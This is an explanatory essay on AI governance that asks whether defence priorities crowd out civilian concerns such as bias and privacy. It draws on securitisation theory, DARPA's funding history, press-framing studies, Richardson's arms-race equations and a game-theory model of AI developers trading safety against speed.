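# Defence and civilian priorities in AI governance, and the risk of an AI arms race

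## What "crowding out" and "arms race" mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems for work that once needed human judgement, such as recognising faces, translating letters or writing software. Governments have two broad reasons to care about it. Civilian concerns are about how AI affects life within a society, including people's rights and privacy, the fairness of decisions that employers and welfare offices make about them, their work and the wider economy. The security agenda, put forward by defence ministries, intelligence services and arms-control diplomats, is about how AI changes the power of states relative to one another. Much of the technology is dual-use, meaning usable for both civilian and military purposes, so the two sets of questions often concern the same companies and products.

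People disagree about whether the security agenda has crowded out civilian concerns. Crowding out means one concern gets less attention, law, institutional effort or money because of another. People also disagree about whether states are in an AI arms race or heading for one. An arms race is a contest in which rivals quickly build up military power in response to each other.

Much of the worry about crowding out comes from civil society. Eric Sears, who directs technology grants at the MacArthur Foundation, a large American funder, sees a real risk that governments will discard the rules that protect safety and rights, and says AI companies and their investors stand to profit from the story of a race between the United States and China. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, calls that story "unsubstantiated" and objects to using it to justify rolling out military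 AI faster. CIVICUS, an alliance of civil society organisations, draws a similar link in *Civil society is pushing for transparent, rights-centred AI governance*, which discusses the defence partnerships of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI alongside faltering efforts at regulation. These critics are advocates or funders of advocacy, and the story of a race could still be true even if companies profit from it.

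Official security bodies take the rivalry as given and ask how to win it. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to speed up the development of artificial general intelligence (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025, *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*).

### Four forms of crowding out

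Critics who warn of crowding out usually mean competition for attention. Newspapers, speeches and committee hearings have room for only some subjects, and an editor who runs a story about drones may drop one about biased hiring software.

Institutions also have mandates, the tasks that a founding law or a minister assigns to them. An agency can keep its staff, budget and public profile while its work moves from discrimination to cyberattacks. The response to HIV/AIDS shows that mandates can shift even as funding grows. According to Elbe's research, summarised in Baele and Thomson's textbook chapter *Securitization Theory*, treating the epidemic as a security threat raised awareness and unlocked resources, which would have looked like a success to anyone who examined only spending. But it also pushed the response away from civil society and towards military and intelligence organisations,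 which had the power to override the civil liberties of people living with the virus.

Civilian priorities can also lose ground through gaps in a law's scope, even when news coverage and budgets show no change. A strict, well-known statute may still not apply to the users who worry people most, because it contains a national security exemption, a clause that excludes defence or security uses. Prabu and Wisniak (2026), in *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability*, point to such clauses in the European Union's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights. They argue that biometric surveillance and algorithmic risk assessment remain largely unregulated in Europe when used for national security.

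The last category is money and skilled people. A bigger defence budget need not reduce anyone's research grant. The supply of experienced AI engineers is harder to increase within a year or two, so in the short term a defence project that hires them is quite likely to take them from other work. Figures on defence hiring alone cannot show whether that work was on civilian safeguards or advertising systems.

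### What would otherwise have happened

Crowding out can only be judged against what would have happened if the security agenda had not grown, which nobody can observe. Evidence that the security side went up is not enough, even if the civilian side went down at the same time, because at least four other explanations can fit the same facts.

The defence and civilian agendas may both be growing, since AI has become a larger subject. A parliament that ignored it ten years ago may now have one committee on AI's economic effects and another on its military uses.

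Security work may also help civilians. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the example of a state that fears biological weapons made with the help of AI. It might require developers to limit what their models can do in biology, or tighten the screening of orders for risky DNA sequences, and everyone would be safer, including people in other countries. A rule that made companies guard the weights of their best models (the learned numbers that make up a trained system) against Chinese copying would also keep them from criminals. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), the paper behind the AI Now Institute's criticism, argues that discarding basic safety engineering in military AI endangers civilians as well as soldiers. These are good reasons to doubt that the two agendas always conflict, but the measures mostly protect life and physical safety. They do little for a job applicant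 whom a biased program has rejected, so the argument covers only part of the civilian agenda.

The two agendas may also be separate, with different ministries, budgets and treaties, so that a change in one does not affect the other. An exemption in a civilian law can fit this account, even though it looks like displacement, if the governments that signed the law would have rejected any version that bound their intelligence services, leaving no law at all.

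A third cause may be weakening the civilian side. A government that dislikes regulation may cut back AI rules for the sake of growth, even without a foreign rival. According to CIVICUS, the United Kingdom and the United States emphasised innovation over regulation when they rejected pledges on AI safety at the 2025 Paris AI Action Summit. This explanation is hard to separate from crowding out because the same politicians often cite competition with China as their reason for deregulating. The security agenda contributed if they could not have passed the measure without that argument, but not if they used it only to justify a decision they had already made.

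Shares make the comparison harder. If a legislature holds 100 hearings on AI in one year, 60 of them about civilian concerns, and 200 some years later, 80 of them civilian, the civilian share falls from 60% to 40% while the number of civilian hearings rises by a third. A critic could correctly cite the fall in share, and a minister the rise in number. Whether crowding out occurred depends on how many civilian hearings the committees would have held if security hearings had not risen from 40 to 120. If the answer is 80, there was no crowding out. If it is 100, the security agenda displaced 20 civilian hearings, and if it is 70, interest in security led to ten more civilian hearings. Shares can also mislead in the other direction. If the total instead fell from 100 to 50, with 40 of them civilian, the civilian share would rise to 80% even though the number of civilian hearings had fallen by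 a third.

Researchers cannot rerun history, but they can test for crowding out by comparing countries, committees or periods in which the security agenda grew at different speeds, or by showing different framings to randomly chosen readers. These methods give better evidence of whether crowding out occurs than a single falling percentage does.

### Limited agenda space

A falling share does mean a falling number if the total cannot grow, so it matters how fixed the total is. In *The rise and fall of social problems*, the sociologists Hilgartner and Bosk (1988) treated public attention as a scarce resource. In their account, problems and the people who promote them compete for attention in the media and other arenas of public discussion, each of which has a finite "carrying capacity". A front page has a limited number of columns, and a committee has a limited number of sitting days. Problems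 also need sustained drama to stay in view, so they come in waves as one definition of what is wrong replaces another.

Hudson's *Celebrity status*, citing a later summary of the theory, describes how unevenly this competition distributes attention. A few problems become celebrities and attract a great deal of it. A larger number get some because professionals, activists and interest groups work to keep them in public view, and most problems stay on the margins.

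Civilian concerns about AI might lose such a contest, because war and great-power rivalry produce dramatic news every week, while a faulty benefits algorithm does its harm slowly and to scattered victims. But Hilgartner and Bosk's model does not by itself predict that outcome. The arenas in the model are linked, so attention to a problem in one can increase attention to it in another. For example, a newspaper story may prompt a hearing, and the hearing may prompt more stories. Attention to military AI could therefore increase attention to civilian AI, and the subject that loses its place on the agenda could be housing or farm policy. Capacities can also change, since a parliament can set up another committee. The model gives a reason to look for displacement where time or space is fixed, and much less reason to expect it where the arena is expanding.

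### How an issue becomes a security issue

Limited space explains why subjects compete, but not why claims about security so often win or what happens to a subject afterwards. The best-known account of both is securitisation theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Securitising an issue means presenting it as a threat so grave that it justifies measures outside ordinary politics.

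The process begins when a speaker with some authority, such as a minister, an agency or a lobby, declares that a danger threatens the survival of something people value. The theory's term for this is the "referent object". It is often the state, but it can also be a national identity, an industry or the planet's climate. An audience then has to accept the claim. This may be the general public, or only the politicians and officials whose consent the speaker needs. Their acceptance makes exceptional measures possible, such as secrecy, emergency powers and the suspension of rights. Until they accept it, the claim is only a "securitising move", which can fail. Baele and Thomson explain that success depends on conditions such as the speaker's legitimacy and the setting.

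The theory borrows from the philosopher J. L. Austin the idea that people use some sentences to act rather than to describe, as when they say "I do" at a wedding. On this view, declaring a threat changes the political situation whether or not the declaration describes the danger well. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) compares terrorism with traffic, which kills far more people each year. Societies put up with traffic, yet since 2001 governments have used terrorism to justify mass surveillance and war. The Covid-19 pandemic shows how quickly emergency measures can follow the declaration of a threat. In March 2020 Emmanuel Macron declared France "at war" with the virus, other leaders spoke in similar terms, and lockdowns and curfews followed, while Sweden largely avoided the language of war and appealed to individual responsibility.

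Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde classed issues as non-political, political or securitised. The state does not deal with non-political issues. It handles political issues through ordinary public policy, with debate, budgets and compromise, while securitised issues have moved beyond those rules. They generally preferred to return issues to ordinary politics, because securitisation leaves less room for dissent. This is also the most likely way for securitisation to lead to crowding out, because once survival is at stake, arguments about fairness or privacy seem dispensable and the people who make them lose their say in decisions.

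AI policy only partly fits the scheme. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells coded 25 American texts on AI from government, technical organisations and the press. They separated language about threats, which identifies an enemy and calls for urgent action, from language about risks, which focuses on causes and long-term management through regulation. Both kinds appeared within the same government. A report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body to the president and Congress, mentioned China 696 times. Militarisation accounted for 10.67% of the codes the researchers assigned to it, and regulation for 3.34%. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, militarisation accounted for 1.60% and regulation for 20.32%. Two of the 25 texts used no security language of either kind.

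Such counts show how officials wrote, but not whether they persuaded an audience, let alone whether a civilian programme suffered. They do make it harder to treat every mention of security as a departure from ordinary politics. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells observe that the reporting duties the 2023 order placed on AI developers resemble standard practice in aviation and pharmaceuticals, and needed no emergency to justify them. They think a system in which the government registered, monitored and controlled every AI model above a certain capability would probably require securitisation first.

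### The objection that some threats are real

Securitisation is the idea that an issue becomes a security threat when powerful people call it one. In *Post-Copenhagen Security Studies*, Knudsen (2001) found the concept useful for studying how governments make security policy, but objected that it gave too little weight to dangers that exist independently of what anyone says. He allowed that politicians do imagine threats, but hardly all politicians at once or most of the time, so scholars have to study both what politicians perceive and what is actually there. The objection has some force for AI, since a foreign military can field better targeting software whether or not anyone calls it a threat.

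Knudsen also noticed that "securitisation" has two nearly opposite meanings. It can mean removing an issue from political debate, so that nobody may question it, or putting a neglected issue on the agenda. Anyone who claims that AI has been securitised at the expense of civilians needs to specify which they mean, since the second might well benefit civilians.

Floyd, who works within the field, replies in *Symposium introduction* that scholars can study how people construct threats without denying that real ones exist. In her view, only a real threat can justify breaking normal rules. She adapts just war theory to set five conditions for beginning a securitisation. There must be an objective threat to something's survival or essential character, and the thing threatened must be worth defending, which she judges by whether it serves basic human needs. The speaker must sincerely intend to protect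 it. The expected good must outweigh the expected harm, and the exceptional measures must have a better chance of success than milder ones. Meeting all five conditions makes securitisation permissible but not obligatory.

Her critics in the same symposium doubt that this helps in practice. Ian Loader, a criminologist, argues that officials in a crisis have little time for such tests and may deny that they are securitising anything. Floyd answers that even in the pandemic, two weeks passed between Boris Johnson's first request that people with symptoms stay at home and a legally binding lockdown. The lawyer Fiona de Londras makes a criticism that matters more for AI. She points out that much of modern counterterrorism consists of routine rules and institutions that never reach the level of an emergency, and Floyd concedes that her theory does not cover them. A good deal of military AI is similarly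 routine and arrives through procurement contracts and annual budgets, so a search for dramatic speeches and emergency decrees would miss it.

Floyd's reply seems to be common ground in this dispute. Whether a threat is real affects whether displacing civilian concerns was justified, but not whether it happened. A government facing a grave danger might be right to postpone a privacy law, but the law would still have been crowded out.

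### The security dilemma

States can also create real threats for each other without wanting to. In this situation, called the security dilemma, the steps one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe, and they respond in kind. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) contrasts this with domestic life, where a householder can put bars on the windows without alarming the neighbours. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy that strong could also seize German trade and colonies, whatever the British intended.

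Jervis compared states to hunters who can catch a stag only by working together. Each would rather share the stag than chase a rabbit alone. But a hunter who suspects that another will run after a rabbit has reason to run first, because the worst outcome is to stay at his post and get nothing. Similarly, all states might prefer mutual disarmament, but they all fear being disarmed while others are armed more than any other outcome. States with compatible aims can therefore end up in competition. *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, a later study of Jervis's argument, centres on this puzzle.

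Jervis argues that the severity of the dilemma depends on whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, and on whether attack or defence has the advantage. The second condition affects whether an arms race levels off, as some invented figures show. Suppose one state adds 100 units of force and its rival needs only 50 to feel as safe as before, because defence has the advantage. The first state responds with 25 and the rival with 12.5, and if they continue this way, the total added never exceeds 200. If attack has the advantage and each response must be 20% larger than the one before, the additions run 100, 120, 144, 173 and keep growing. AI seems to make the first condition hard to meet. Software that finds flaws in computer code can help repair a power grid's controls or break into them, and an outside observer can count warships more easily than work out what a trained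 model is for.

An arms race is one possible result of a security dilemma. States facing the dilemma may hold back, and a race may instead begin because one side wants conquest. Jervis warned against assuming that a rival's intentions are innocent. British leaders in the 1930s treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances, and their policy helped to destroy Europe. Commercial rivalry between AI companies, however fierce, is an arms race only if it feeds a build-up of military power. Scholars usually also require that the build-up be rapid and that each side be reacting to the other.

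Jervis argued that the security dilemma is weaker when a state has pressing domestic uses for its money, because it then gains less from getting ahead in arms and loses more from a race. Restraint is harder where a military-industrial complex values arms for their own sake. If this holds for AI, strong civilian claims on money, engineers and political time restrain military competition, and a security agenda that crowded them out would weaken that restraint.

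## Defence funding and civilian principles, 1958–2022

The US military was funding AI research about sixty years before governments agreed on principles for how AI should treat their citizens. For most of that time, security priorities had few civilian ones to displace, because hardly anyone had organised around AI's effects on rights, fairness or privacy.

### Military money and the first AI laboratories

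According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of American government support for computing, the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College that launched AI ran on $7,500 from the Rockefeller Foundation and on salaries from private companies. But the military also funded early AI research. The Air Force paid for nearly all the work on the Logic Theorist, which proved theorems in logic and which many people regard as the first successful AI program. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky started an AI project after the director of a military-funded laboratory verbally agreed to give them a room and a few staff.

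AI research changed in scale when the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) began funding it. The Pentagon had set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) in 1958, which became DARPA in 1972 when Congress added "Defense" to the name. ARPA opened a computing office in 1962 and then supplied most of the country's AI funding until the 1990s. It built up large research centres at MIT, Stanford and what is now Carnegie Mellon University.

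J. C. R. Licklider, the psychologist who first ran the office, justified the spending by saying that AI was a key to better military command and control, but he left researchers alone. One ARPA programme at MIT put about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget into AI with few specific objectives, and the leading scientists felt essentially no pressure to produce immediate applications for the first ten to fifteen years. Some of the work later reached civilians. In 1971 DARPA began a five-year programme on understanding speech, then ended it because managers thought it had missed its goals. Two graduate students who had worked on the problem at Carnegie Mellon later founded Dragon Systems, whose dictation software found early users among people with disabilities. Budget tables would list this research as defence spending, so they are a poor guide to who benefits from it.

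### The Mansfield Amendment

In 1969, as the Vietnam War made the armed forces unpopular, Congress tried to reduce the military's influence over academic science. The Mansfield Amendment, named after Senator Mike Mansfield, barred the Pentagon from funding research without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation".

The law changed little at first. *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act*, a review by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the armed services had disqualified 434 of about 6,600 projects. About half of these were due to receive money that year, a total of $8.8 million, or 2% of the research budget. The Navy gave up a 14-year study of tooth decay, and the Army dropped some pure mathematics. ARPA disqualified nothing, but the auditors questioned its $9.6 million project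 to build computer tools for behavioural science, which they thought might belong with the National Science Foundation, a civilian agency.

The amendment had more influence on how officials later chose and defended projects. According to Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002), Congress repealed it within a year, but the Pentagon kept the habits it had formed. Larry Roberts, who directed ARPA's computing office at the time, recalled that the agency wrote its AI submissions to Congress to stress possible impact over theory. George Heilmeier, DARPA's director from 1975 to 1977, demanded practical results from every programme, and the computing office went from roughly 60% basic research to roughly 60% applied research. Heilmeier's own views contributed greatly to this shift, as did a sceptical British report on AI in 1973. Still, the outcome was awkward for those who had wanted less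 military influence over science. Several basic computing programmes moved to the National Science Foundation, but DARPA remained the main funder of AI and now wanted the work to serve military ends more directly.

### The Strategic Computing Initiative

The largest programme of this kind began in 1983 with DARPA's *Strategic Computing*, a plan for machines that could see, understand speech and reason. DARPA promised the Army a self-driving vehicle, Air Force pilots an electronic assistant, and the Navy a system to help manage battles around an aircraft carrier. It budgeted $50 million for 1984, $95 million for 1985 and $150 million for 1986, and expected to spend about $600 million over five years. The three military applications accounted for only 12% to 18% of the annual budgets up to 1986. Most of the rest was for chips, computer designs, software and shared facilities, and DARPA predicted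 large benefits for the civilian economy.

Foreign competition helped to sell the plan. In 1981 Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, a government programme to build computers capable of reasoning. Edward Feigenbaum, an American AI researcher, warned Congress that Japan might take over the field. Anthony Battista, a senior staff member of the House Armed Services Committee, then urged DARPA to spend substantially more than the $50 million it had requested. But DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, and the head of its computing office, Robert Kahn, had visited Japan and concluded that the Japanese were far behind and on the wrong technical path. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," Cooper later told Roland and Shiman, admitting that he had used the argument unabashedly in private meetings with members of Congress.

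Cooper's tactic closely resembles a securitising move, and it would fail Floyd's test of sincerity. But the result was an ordinary appropriation, with no emergency powers or suspension of rights. The money also came through because the Reagan administration was already expanding the defence budget and many computer scientists believed that chips, computer design and AI were ready for rapid progress. The episode shows that officials can win money by invoking a rival they do not fear, which is a reason for caution about later speeches on China.

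Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group that grew out of a discussion among researchers at Xerox, opposed the programme. Its members warned of "killer robots" and of software that might start a nuclear war without a human decision. Critics also complained that defence was taking resources from civilian life. *Strategic Computing in the New York Review of Books* (Newman, 1984), a message to an online AI discussion group, described an article by Emma Rothschild, who taught at MIT, that cited the programme as an example of misdirected economic policy.

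DARPA spent just over $1 billion on Strategic Computing between 1983 and 1993 without achieving the machine intelligence it had promised. It cancelled the self-driving vehicle and the pilot's assistant, largely because computer vision and the software meant to reproduce expert judgement fell short. The programme did give the Navy two useful planning systems, and its speech work met or exceeded its goals. A logistics program called DART helped to move troops and supplies in the Gulf War of 1991, and a former ARPA director reportedly said that it justified all the agency's investment in AI. Roland and Shiman conclude that the programme failed because its parts were never integrated into a system, though they think it spent its money as well as most government research does. *Computer technology*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, calls it misleading to label the programme a failure,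 because its aims were so varied.

The programme also allows a rough test of whether defence crowded out civilian AI funding. The table shows the combined National Research Council figures for basic and applied AI research, including Strategic Computing.

| Year | Defence ($ million) | Civilian agencies ($ million) | Civilian share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 88.6 | 17.0 | 16.1% |
| 1985 | 132.6 | 24.5 | 15.6% |
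| 1986 | 217.5 | 34.5 | 13.7% |
| 1987 | 220.5 | 36.5 | 14.2% |
| 1988 | 229.0 | 45.0 | 16.4% |

Civilian agencies' share of the funding dipped as Strategic Computing expanded, then recovered, but their spending rose every year. If the programme held back civilian funding at all, it only slowed its growth. These agencies mostly funded AI in fields such as health, science and space. The figures are almost no guide to funding for research on AI's effects on rights or fairness, which was not yet a budget category.

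### Security strategies from 2017

By 2017 private companies had overtaken DARPA as the main force in AI. Machine learning, in which a system finds patterns in large amounts of data rather than following hand-written rules, had made AI commercially valuable. Governments began to publish national AI strategies.

In July 2017 China's State Council issued a plan to make China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. American officials often cited its call for closer links between civilian and military research, but much of the plan was about industry, and it also called for laws, ethical standards and retraining for workers. That September Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever became the leader in AI would rule the world. He then said that nobody should have a monopoly and that Russia would share its knowledge, but people who quote him usually leave this out. Neither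 the plan nor the speech is by itself evidence of an arms race, but American advocates of faster military AI could cite both.

Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, had already set up Project Maven in April 2017 to bring machine learning into military intelligence. Its first task was to pick out vehicles, people and other objects in drone video, because the armed forces were collecting far more footage than analysts could watch. In September 2018 DARPA announced a $2 billion campaign to develop the next wave of AI technologies (DARPA, 2018).

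Google was one of Maven's contractors, and many of its employees learned of the work only in early 2018. More than 3,000 of them signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, which began "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war", and some resigned. Google replied that its software was for non-offensive uses. In June it said it would not renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out building weapons, a commitment it dropped in 2025. The protest worked at Google because the company depended on engineers who could easily find other jobs, but Maven continued with other contractors.

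In February 2020, the Pentagon also adopted ethical principles for its own use of AI. It said its systems should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Under "equitable", it promised deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias, a concern that had come largely from research on civilian systems. This is some evidence that the defence and civilian agendas can inform each other. But the Pentagon decides for itself what the principles require, and a person harmed by a biased military system could not use them to bring a claim.

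In March 2021 the final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned that the United States was not prepared to defend itself or compete in the age of AI. The commission wanted the armed forces to be "AI-ready" by 2025. It also made recommendations on privacy and civil liberties, and proposed raising federal spending on non-defence AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026. This large increase in civilian research was part of its response to China, but it was meant to build scientific and economic strength and would not necessarily have protected people from faulty algorithms.

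### Research on bias and the first civilian principles

The civilian agenda took shape in the same years, for reasons that had little to do with China. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would commit further crimes. Among defendants in one Florida county who did not reoffend within two years, the program had rated 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. The program's developer replied that a given score predicted reoffending about equally well for both groups. Mathematicians and computer scientists then showed that both sides could be right. If two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect program generally cannot produce scores that mean the same thing for both groups and also have the same error rates for both. Deciding which kind of fairness matters more is a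 political question, which gave legislators a reason to get involved.

In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested how accurately three commercial face-analysis systems classified people as men or women, using photographs of members of parliament from six countries. The error rate reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women and never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

In May 2019 the members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, and six other countries endorsed AI principles on matters such as fairness, transparency and accountability. The G20, which includes China and Russia, adopted principles drawn from them a month later. In November 2021 all 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics that rejected the use of AI for mass surveillance. The United States was not a member at the time. None of these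 texts was legally binding, and governments with very different records on surveillance could sign them with few consequences.

The European Commission went further in April 2021, when it proposed the AI Act. The draft would have banned a few practices and imposed duties on developers of high-risk systems, including those for hiring, credit and policing. Companies could have faced fines of up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. The draft did not apply to systems exclusively for military purposes, an exemption that later negotiations widened. In Europe, at least, the civilian agenda had produced a proposal for binding law while the security agenda was growing. Because of the exemption, however, the law would not cover some of the most dangerous uses.

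### How the press wrote about AI

Two studies by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, measured how often the press described AI as a contest. One of them, *Mainframes* (2020), searched more than 4,000 English-language articles from 2012 to 2019 in Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs for what it called the competition frame, meaning any description of AI development as a race between two or more actors. It also recorded whether each writer used the frame to explain the world or argue for a change, or criticised the frame itself.

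The number of articles that framed AI as a competition grew, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015. CSET took this as a sign that reporting had become more varied. Most uses of the frame were explanatory. In the United States, those who most often invoked competition to argue for change came from the technology sector, the Senate and the Pentagon, which fits the worry that those who benefit from the story of a race help to spread it. Abroad, they came most often from the French and Russian governments. But the articles came from only three outlets, two of them for readers interested in defence or foreign policy, so they are little evidence of what the general public was reading.

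Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) covered much more of the press in a follow-up, *Contending Frames*. They searched 7.9 million articles published by 325 American sources between 2012 and 2020, and found 125,567 that mentioned AI. They compared the competition frame with three others. "Killer Robots" covered autonomous weapons, which diplomats had been discussing since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. "World Without Work" was about machines replacing workers, and "Economic Gold Rush" was about the wealth AI might create.

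| Frame | Occurrences, 2012–2020 | Occurrences, 2020 | Share of AI articles, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1,702 | 728 | 1.3% |
| World Without Work | 688 | 301 | 0.5% |
| Economic Gold Rush | 670 | 337 | 0.6% |
| Killer Robots | 480 | 96 | 0.2% |

Competition was the most common of the four in 2020, with more than twice as many occurrences as World Without Work, the fear of losing work. World Without Work's share had been falling since 2015, but 44% of its occurrences over the nine years came in 2020 because the number of articles on AI had grown so quickly.

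The counts do not closely match the security agenda either. The competition frame included rivalry between companies, and articles using it mentioned Google more than any other organisation. The software looked for words such as "battle" or "arms race" near a mention of AI, so it would have counted a story about two firms fighting over customers. Killer Robots, the frame most directly about weapons, had become the rarest of the four after nearly matching competition in 2015. More than 95% of the articles on AI used none of the frames. Imbrie and colleagues also noticed a frame about biased systems but did not count it, so the study has no figure for what was perhaps the main civilian concern of the period.

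### Growth on both sides

In 2016 the civilian agenda consisted mainly of research papers and investigative journalism. By 2022 it also included a UNESCO recommendation and a draft law for the whole European Union. Security priorities probably had not reduced the civilian agenda in absolute terms, but security measures arguably became law more easily than civilian ones, especially in the United States.

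In the same week of October 2022, the United States published voluntary principles on the use of AI and imposed binding export controls on AI chips. The White House released the principles, its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, on 4 October. The Blueprint said that people should be protected from unsafe systems, algorithmic discrimination and abuse of their data, should know when an automated system is being used on them, and should be able to turn to a human instead where appropriate. On 7 October the Commerce Department restricted the sale to China of the most advanced AI chips and of equipment for making advanced chips, and limited the help that Americans could give to Chinese chip factories. All of these restrictions were in force within two weeks.

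Crowding out is not the only explanation for this contrast. Congress had long ago given the executive branch wide powers over exports, whereas new duties for private employers or lenders would mostly have needed new legislation. The White House would have faced that obstacle even if it had no interest in China. The Commerce Department also cited human rights abuses, alongside China's military modernisation, as a reason for the chip controls, so even this measure was not purely about military power. The controls were meant to slow a rival rather than build up American arms, so they are better evidence of strategic competition in AI than of an arms race.

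The comparison is closer in Congress, where both agendas needed new laws. In August 2022 President Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act, which provided about $52 billion for the American semiconductor industry and which supporters had promoted partly as a response to China. In July a House committee had voted 53 to 2 for a federal privacy bill that would have required large companies to assess their algorithms for harm, but the bill never reached a vote of the full House. The main disputes were about whether it should override stronger state laws, above all California's, and how far individuals should be able to sue. Those disputes would probably have held the bill up even if Congress had spent no time on chips.

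## Models of a technology race and what it does to safety, 1935–2022

Since 1935, mathematicians have modelled how rivals in a race might spend more and more on arms. Since at least 2013, they have also modelled how rivals might release a technology before they know how to control it. These models help to identify what would start a race, what would make it dangerous and which of those conditions a government could change, but they cannot show whether a race is under way.

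### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson was an English mathematician and pacifist who pioneered the forecasting of weather by calculation. From 1935 he published work that treated arms races in a similar way, with one equation for each of two rival states:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the two states' levels of arms, and dx/dt and dy/dt are their rates of change. k and l measure how strongly each state reacts to the other's arms, while a and b measure how much the cost of its own arms restrains it. The grievances g and h would lead each state to arm even if the other had no weapons.

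Suppose a and b are 1, g and h are 10, and k and l are 0.5. Starting with no arms, both states arm quickly at first, then slow down and settle at 20. At that level, the rival's arms push each state's arms up by 10 a year and its grievance adds another 10, while cost pulls them down by 20. If k and l are 1.2 instead, the upward push always exceeds the restraint from cost. At 20, the push is 34 a year and the restraint is 20, and the difference grows as the states arm. Both states pass 85 after five years and 300 after ten.

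The race levels off if the product of the two states' restraints (ab) is greater than the product of their reactions (kl). Grievances affect only the level at which it settles. One state can also stop a runaway race alone by increasing its own restraint, though few governments would choose to end up with fewer arms than their rival. If one state doubled its restraint to 2 in the second example, its arms would settle at about 39 and its rival's at about 57.

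The condition is a precise version of Jervis's point that domestic needs restrain arms races. Pensions, schools and civilian research compete with arms for money, so they raise the restraints a and b. If two states have reactions of 0.7 and restraints of 1, their rivalry is stable, because the product of the restraints, 1, is more than the product of the reactions, 0.49. If civilian claims weakened and both restraints fell to 0.6, their product would be 0.36, and spending would grow without limit even though neither state had become more hostile.

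Richardson found that the equations were a good fit for the military budgets of Europe's rival alliances from 1909 to 1913, though five years is a small sample. He did not think such races were inevitable, and said the equations described what people would do if they did not stop to think. The equations do not include decisions by states, a finishing line or a dangerous technology.

### Racing to the precipice

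Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a contest to build the first very powerful AI. The competing teams could be companies or states. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum called μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, so a level of 0.4 means a 60% chance of disaster.

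A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities. The leader is 0.2 ahead, enmity is 0.5, and the leader has chosen a safety level s. The follower can win only by going more than 0.2 below that level. If it does, its AI succeeds with a probability just under s − 0.2, which is also its expected payoff. If it accepts defeat, the leader succeeds with probability s and the follower values that success at 0.5, so it can expect 0.5s. It gains nothing by undercutting when the two are equal:

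s − 0.2 = 0.5s, so s = 0.4

For any lead Δ and enmity e, the same step gives s − Δ = s(1 − e), so the leader's safety level is s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. In this example, the leader wins the race and the chance of disaster is 60%.

The leader could not sustain a higher safety level. If it took every precaution, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.8, raising its expected payoff from 0.5 to almost 0.8. The leader would then cut its own precautions to get back in front, and the two would undercut each other until the leader's safety level fell to 0.4. The expected payoffs would then be 0.4 for the leader and 0.2 for the follower, compared with 1 and 0.5 under full safety. A lead of 0.5 or more would have made full safety possible, and disaster would have been certain if neither had a lead.

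Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams with less information. If no team knows any capability, even its own, all choose a safety level of μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1, where n is the number of teams. A small cut in safety, ε, raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth se, so the expected gain is seε/μ. The cut also lowers the team's expected payoff by ε/n, because the team already had a 1/n chance of winning and a win is now riskier. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en). If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), again up to 1.

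The table applies these formulas to a μ of 2. A higher μ means that skill matters more and cutting corners matters less.

| Chance of disaster | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team knows any capability | 0% | 20% | 0% | 60% |
| Each team knows only its own | 19% | 44% | 33% | 67% |
| Every team knows all capabilities | 23% | 45% | 42% | 67% |

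In this model, more teams, more enmity and more information all tend to raise the risk. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut its precautions. But more information can also lower the risk. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of only 0.5, the risk is 67% if the teams know all capabilities and 78% if they know only their own. The finding about information also depends on the assumption that any lead decides the race. If a small lead only improves the odds of winning, public information is usually safer than private information, because rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less.

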